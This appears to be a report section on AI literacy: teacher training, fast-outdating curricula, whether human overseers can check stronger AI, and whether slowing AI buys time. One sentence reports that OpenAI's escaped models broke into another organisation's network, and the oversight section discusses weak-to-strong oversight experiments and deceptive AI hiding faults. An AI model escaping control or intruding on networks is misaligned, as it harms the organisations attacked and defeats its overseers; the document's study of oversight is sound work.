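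Even a good curriculum needs prepared teachers. An Indian education official said the challenge would be to reach more than 10 million of them. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that most teachers in the United States use AI for their work but few have had formal training in how it works. Utah has done unusually well. In a year, its AI education specialist led training for more than 7,000 teachers, almost a third of the state's public school teachers. An eight-person team also gave more than 150 training sessions around the state, funded by a $500,000 grant from a local healthcare provider, or about $3,300 a session.

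At that pace, Utah would need more than three years to train everyone once, and by then the first teachers' training would be three years old. School policies also go out of date quickly. In *Finding Our Way Forward*, Morales, who leads technology at a school in Wisconsin, writes that by the time a school approves its policy on an AI tool, developers have often updated or replaced the tool.

The shortage is less serious for civic education than for technical lessons. Utah's training for teachers starts with how AI works, bias, made-up answers, ethics and privacy, and teachers can then learn particular tools. Civics teachers already know how a committee works, what a court can order and how to request a public record. They need to learn a few facts about how companies test and release models, which is much less work than learning to teach computer science.

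### What goes out of date

Planners can choose material partly by how often somebody will have to check it.

| Content | Example | How often to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in current tools | A chatbot misspells the names of countries | Before each lesson |
| Limits on what AI can do | AI can't do research-level mathematics | Every term, or leave it out |
| Laws and bills | EU employers must ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy | Every term |
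| How companies develop models | Staff use a model before the public does | Every year |
| Incentives | A company gains if people believe its model is safe | Rarely |
| Rules of evidence | A failed test may only mean that the testers missed something | Almost never |

Two of these examples are already wrong. AI can do research-level mathematics, and the EU replaced its duty on employers with a weaker one less than 18 months after the original took effect.

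#### Does AI lack understanding?

At the basic level of one competence in the OECD and European Union framework, students learn that AI is a non-human tool that "lacks authentic context or understanding". The claim about context is partly out of date because current systems can read a user's files, search the web and keep notes from earlier conversations. They still lack first-hand experience, such as living in the user's town, and if that is what "authentic context" means, the framework should explain it.

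The claim about understanding is harder to judge. Teachers usually decide that a student understands an idea if the student can explain it and apply it to a new problem. By that standard, a model that solves unpublished research problems understands a good deal of mathematics. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem that AI solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own.

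Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, warn against this kind of inference, arguing that performing a task well doesn't prove that a system has the abilities people associate with the task. They are right that a test score can't show that a model grasps anything the way a person does. But it also can't show that the model doesn't, and the word "authentic" lets people dismiss any future result.

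Students may also wrongly conclude that if AI doesn't understand anything, it can't outwit a security team. OpenAI's escaped models broke into another organisation's network, whether or not they understood what they were doing. A teacher could instead say that AI isn't a person, does some things better than any person, and can still be wrong. Older students could debate what understanding means and what evidence would change their minds.

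#### The garbled map

Before the school year began in August 2026, teachers and principals in Charleston, South Carolina, watched an instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff, ask an AI tool for a world map. Gecker and Bynum report that the tool labelled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa". Bickerstaff recommended the demonstration for students who trust AI too much.

The misspelled map is memorable, and it shows that AI can produce nonsense that looks finished. But a system that writes and runs its own programs could draw the same map from a public file of borders and names and spell every country correctly. A student who gets a perfect map at home may decide that the teacher was wrong or that developers have solved the problem. The demonstration also relies on errors that the audience can recognize. Teachers laughed because they knew how to spell Egypt, but few voters would notice a wrong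 registration deadline.

Demonstrations like this become harder as AI improves. If a model gets 20% of a certain kind of question wrong, a student who asks five has a 67% chance of seeing at least one mistake. If it gets only 1% wrong, the chance falls to 5%, and the student may conclude that it never makes mistakes. A class of 25 students who ask five questions each would still have a 72% chance of finding at least one, provided they check every answer.

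A better version of the map lesson would repeat the same request every year and keep the results. After three years, students would have a record of how fast the tool had changed, and could discuss why a mistake from the first year is weak evidence of how the tool performs in the third. Teachers could also hand out a map with one wrong border in a region the class doesn't know well, and ask students how they would find the error.

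#### Questions that last

Morales teaches older students to ask why developers choose particular sites for data centres, who benefits, who bears the costs, and whether Native Nations have had a meaningful say. Most of these questions also applied to nineteenth-century railways and will probably still apply when data centres look quite different. Students have to look up the answers because those will change.

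The school's technical lessons may become outdated sooner. From second grade, children sort buttons by colour, size or shape to learn how people label data for training AI. The exercise is a good introduction to systems that learn from labelled examples, but a language model does most of its early learning from unlabelled text.

A course can keep its lasting questions in the textbook and put everything else on a dated sheet. For example, the textbook would include the question of who can stop a company from releasing a model, and the sheet would list the current regulator and any bill that might change its powers. One education ministry or university could update the sheet each term for every school in the country. China's education ministry calls its framework the 2026 edition, so teachers can at least tell how old it is.

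### Whether overseers must match what they oversee

Lasting knowledge won't help people oversee AI much if they also have to match its abilities. But checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Most people would need some time to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, even if no person could have found the proof, though somebody still has to make sure that it proves the right statement.

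People also oversee specialists who know far more than they do. In 1963 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that patients can't judge the quality of medical care the way they judge most things they buy, and that licensing and professional ethics partly make up for this. Jurors who couldn't perform an operation decide whether a surgeon was negligent, after hearing from other surgeons, and elected governments dismiss generals. The overseers control something the specialist needs, such as a licence, a budget or a command, and can judge by results.

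But these arrangements work only if bad results appear in time for somebody to act, and if another expert can explain what went wrong. Patients can usually tell whether a broken leg has healed, but if a treatment causes cancer 20 years later, they find out too late to choose a better doctor, so they have to rely on researchers who compare thousands of cases. If no researcher understands the treatment either, licensing boards have to guess.

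The FrontierMath test shows how experts may come to need help even with checking. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI had to correct or remove 147 of the 350 problems (42%) in the whole test, even though mathematicians had written and reviewed them. OpenAI, which funded the test, found more errors than expected while using it. Epoch AI then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians checked one by one.

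This case offers evidence for both sides. People could confirm the mistakes once the models flagged them, which supports the view that checking is easier than doing. But people had missed those mistakes the first time, and they may still be missing others that the models didn't flag. The faults also weren't deliberately hidden, as a deceptive AI system's might be.

Joshua Engels and colleagues tested in 2025 how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. They had weaker language models oversee stronger ones in four games and measured ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher can expect to win about ten games out of eleven. With a gap that large, the overseers succeeded 52% of the time in debates but no more than 14% of the time in the other three games, one of which involved finding a hidden weakness in computer code. Human overseers may do better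 because they can limit what a system has access to, but the experiment gives little support to the idea that checking is always easier.

So whether citizens can oversee a system depends on what they use it for.

| | A human expert can judge the work | No human expert can judge the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Mistakes show up soon and people can undo them** | Allow it, with complaints and appeals. Example: software that schedules buses | Try it on a small scale and judge by results. Example: a new method of forecasting local weather |
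| **Mistakes show up late or people can't undo them** | Have experts examine it first. Example: a design for a bridge | Limit it or wait. Example: an AI system that trains its own successor without supervision |

Citizens can decide which of these cases a system belongs in without matching its abilities, but they need to ask who could tell if it were wrong, how soon, and what anyone could do about it. A passenger who can't fly a plane can still refuse to board one that no mechanic has been able to inspect. But the passenger has to know that nobody inspected it, and voters likewise depend on developers or regulators to disclose when experts can no longer check a model's work.

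Other AI systems could do some of the checking, as they did for FrontierMath. But because models share errors, this helps most when people can confirm what the checker finds.

Waiting is also risky. If a model designs a cancer treatment that no doctor fully understands, patients may die while regulators look for a way to test it. In that case a careful trial might be safe enough, because researchers can judge the treatment by its results and stop if patients get worse. An experiment whose failure could affect everyone at once would be much harder to justify.

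### Reaching adults, building expert bodies and slowing AI

On the earlier assumptions, about 89% of voters in 2035 will never have taken the school course, so schools alone will miss nearly all voters for years. In *AI Literacy Review*, Kennedy (2026) surveys developments in October 2026, including library partnerships, an executive order requiring AI training for Utah's state workers, and a project in which high school students teach older people about digital safety. But much of the material is for employees, executives or other professional groups, and some of the libraries' partners are companies such as Microsoft, so adults may learn to use AI at work without learning how to question its makers.

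Before some statewide votes in Oregon, a group of about 20 voters chosen to represent the state spends several days studying a proposed law and questioning its supporters and opponents. The group writes a one-page statement of the main facts and arguments, which the state prints in the official guide it mails to households. John Gastil and colleagues found that voters who read these statements knew more about the measures. Only about half of voters had heard of the process, but it can still reach far more people in one election than a school course can in several years. A statement on an AI measure could also describe what has changed since the last vote.

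Expert bodies can learn faster still, because a government has to train hundreds of people instead of millions. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States already test models. A standing body can revise its tests within weeks and read confidential documents that teachers never see. But its staff may also fall behind the systems they test, and politicians can close it. The US Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technical questions, then stopped funding it in 1995. Citizens would therefore need to know enough about such a body to notice if it lost staff, money or access to models.

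Developers could also slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. The company also planned, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Smaller-scale research would continue.

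The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from a model, but a small effect is plausible when one company delays one training run and its competitors don't. If every six-week delay gained two and a half days, gaining a year would take 146 delays, or about 17 years of delaying. Longer or shared pauses might gain much more time, so this calculation is only a reason not to rely on one company's delays.

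An agreement among all leading developers to delay their next models could provide more time, but schools would still gain little from it. Governments would have to verify the agreement and persuade rival countries to join, and the delay would also postpone any benefits those models might bring.

| Measure | What one extra year would add |
|---|---|
| A school course for ages 11 to 17 | One year group, or 1.6% of voters |
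| Teacher training at Utah's pace | Almost a third of teachers |
| The SAFE AI Act, if it became law | Two-thirds of the 18 months before most of its measures take effect |
| A testing agency | A year to hire staff and try out tests on models that aren't changing as fast |

Even a five-year halt would raise the share of voters who had taken the school course by only about 8 percentage points. The case for slowing AI therefore depends much more on what regulators, teachers and researchers could do with the time than on waiting for a better-educated generation. An agency that receives its budget only at the end of a year-long delay would gain almost nothing from it.
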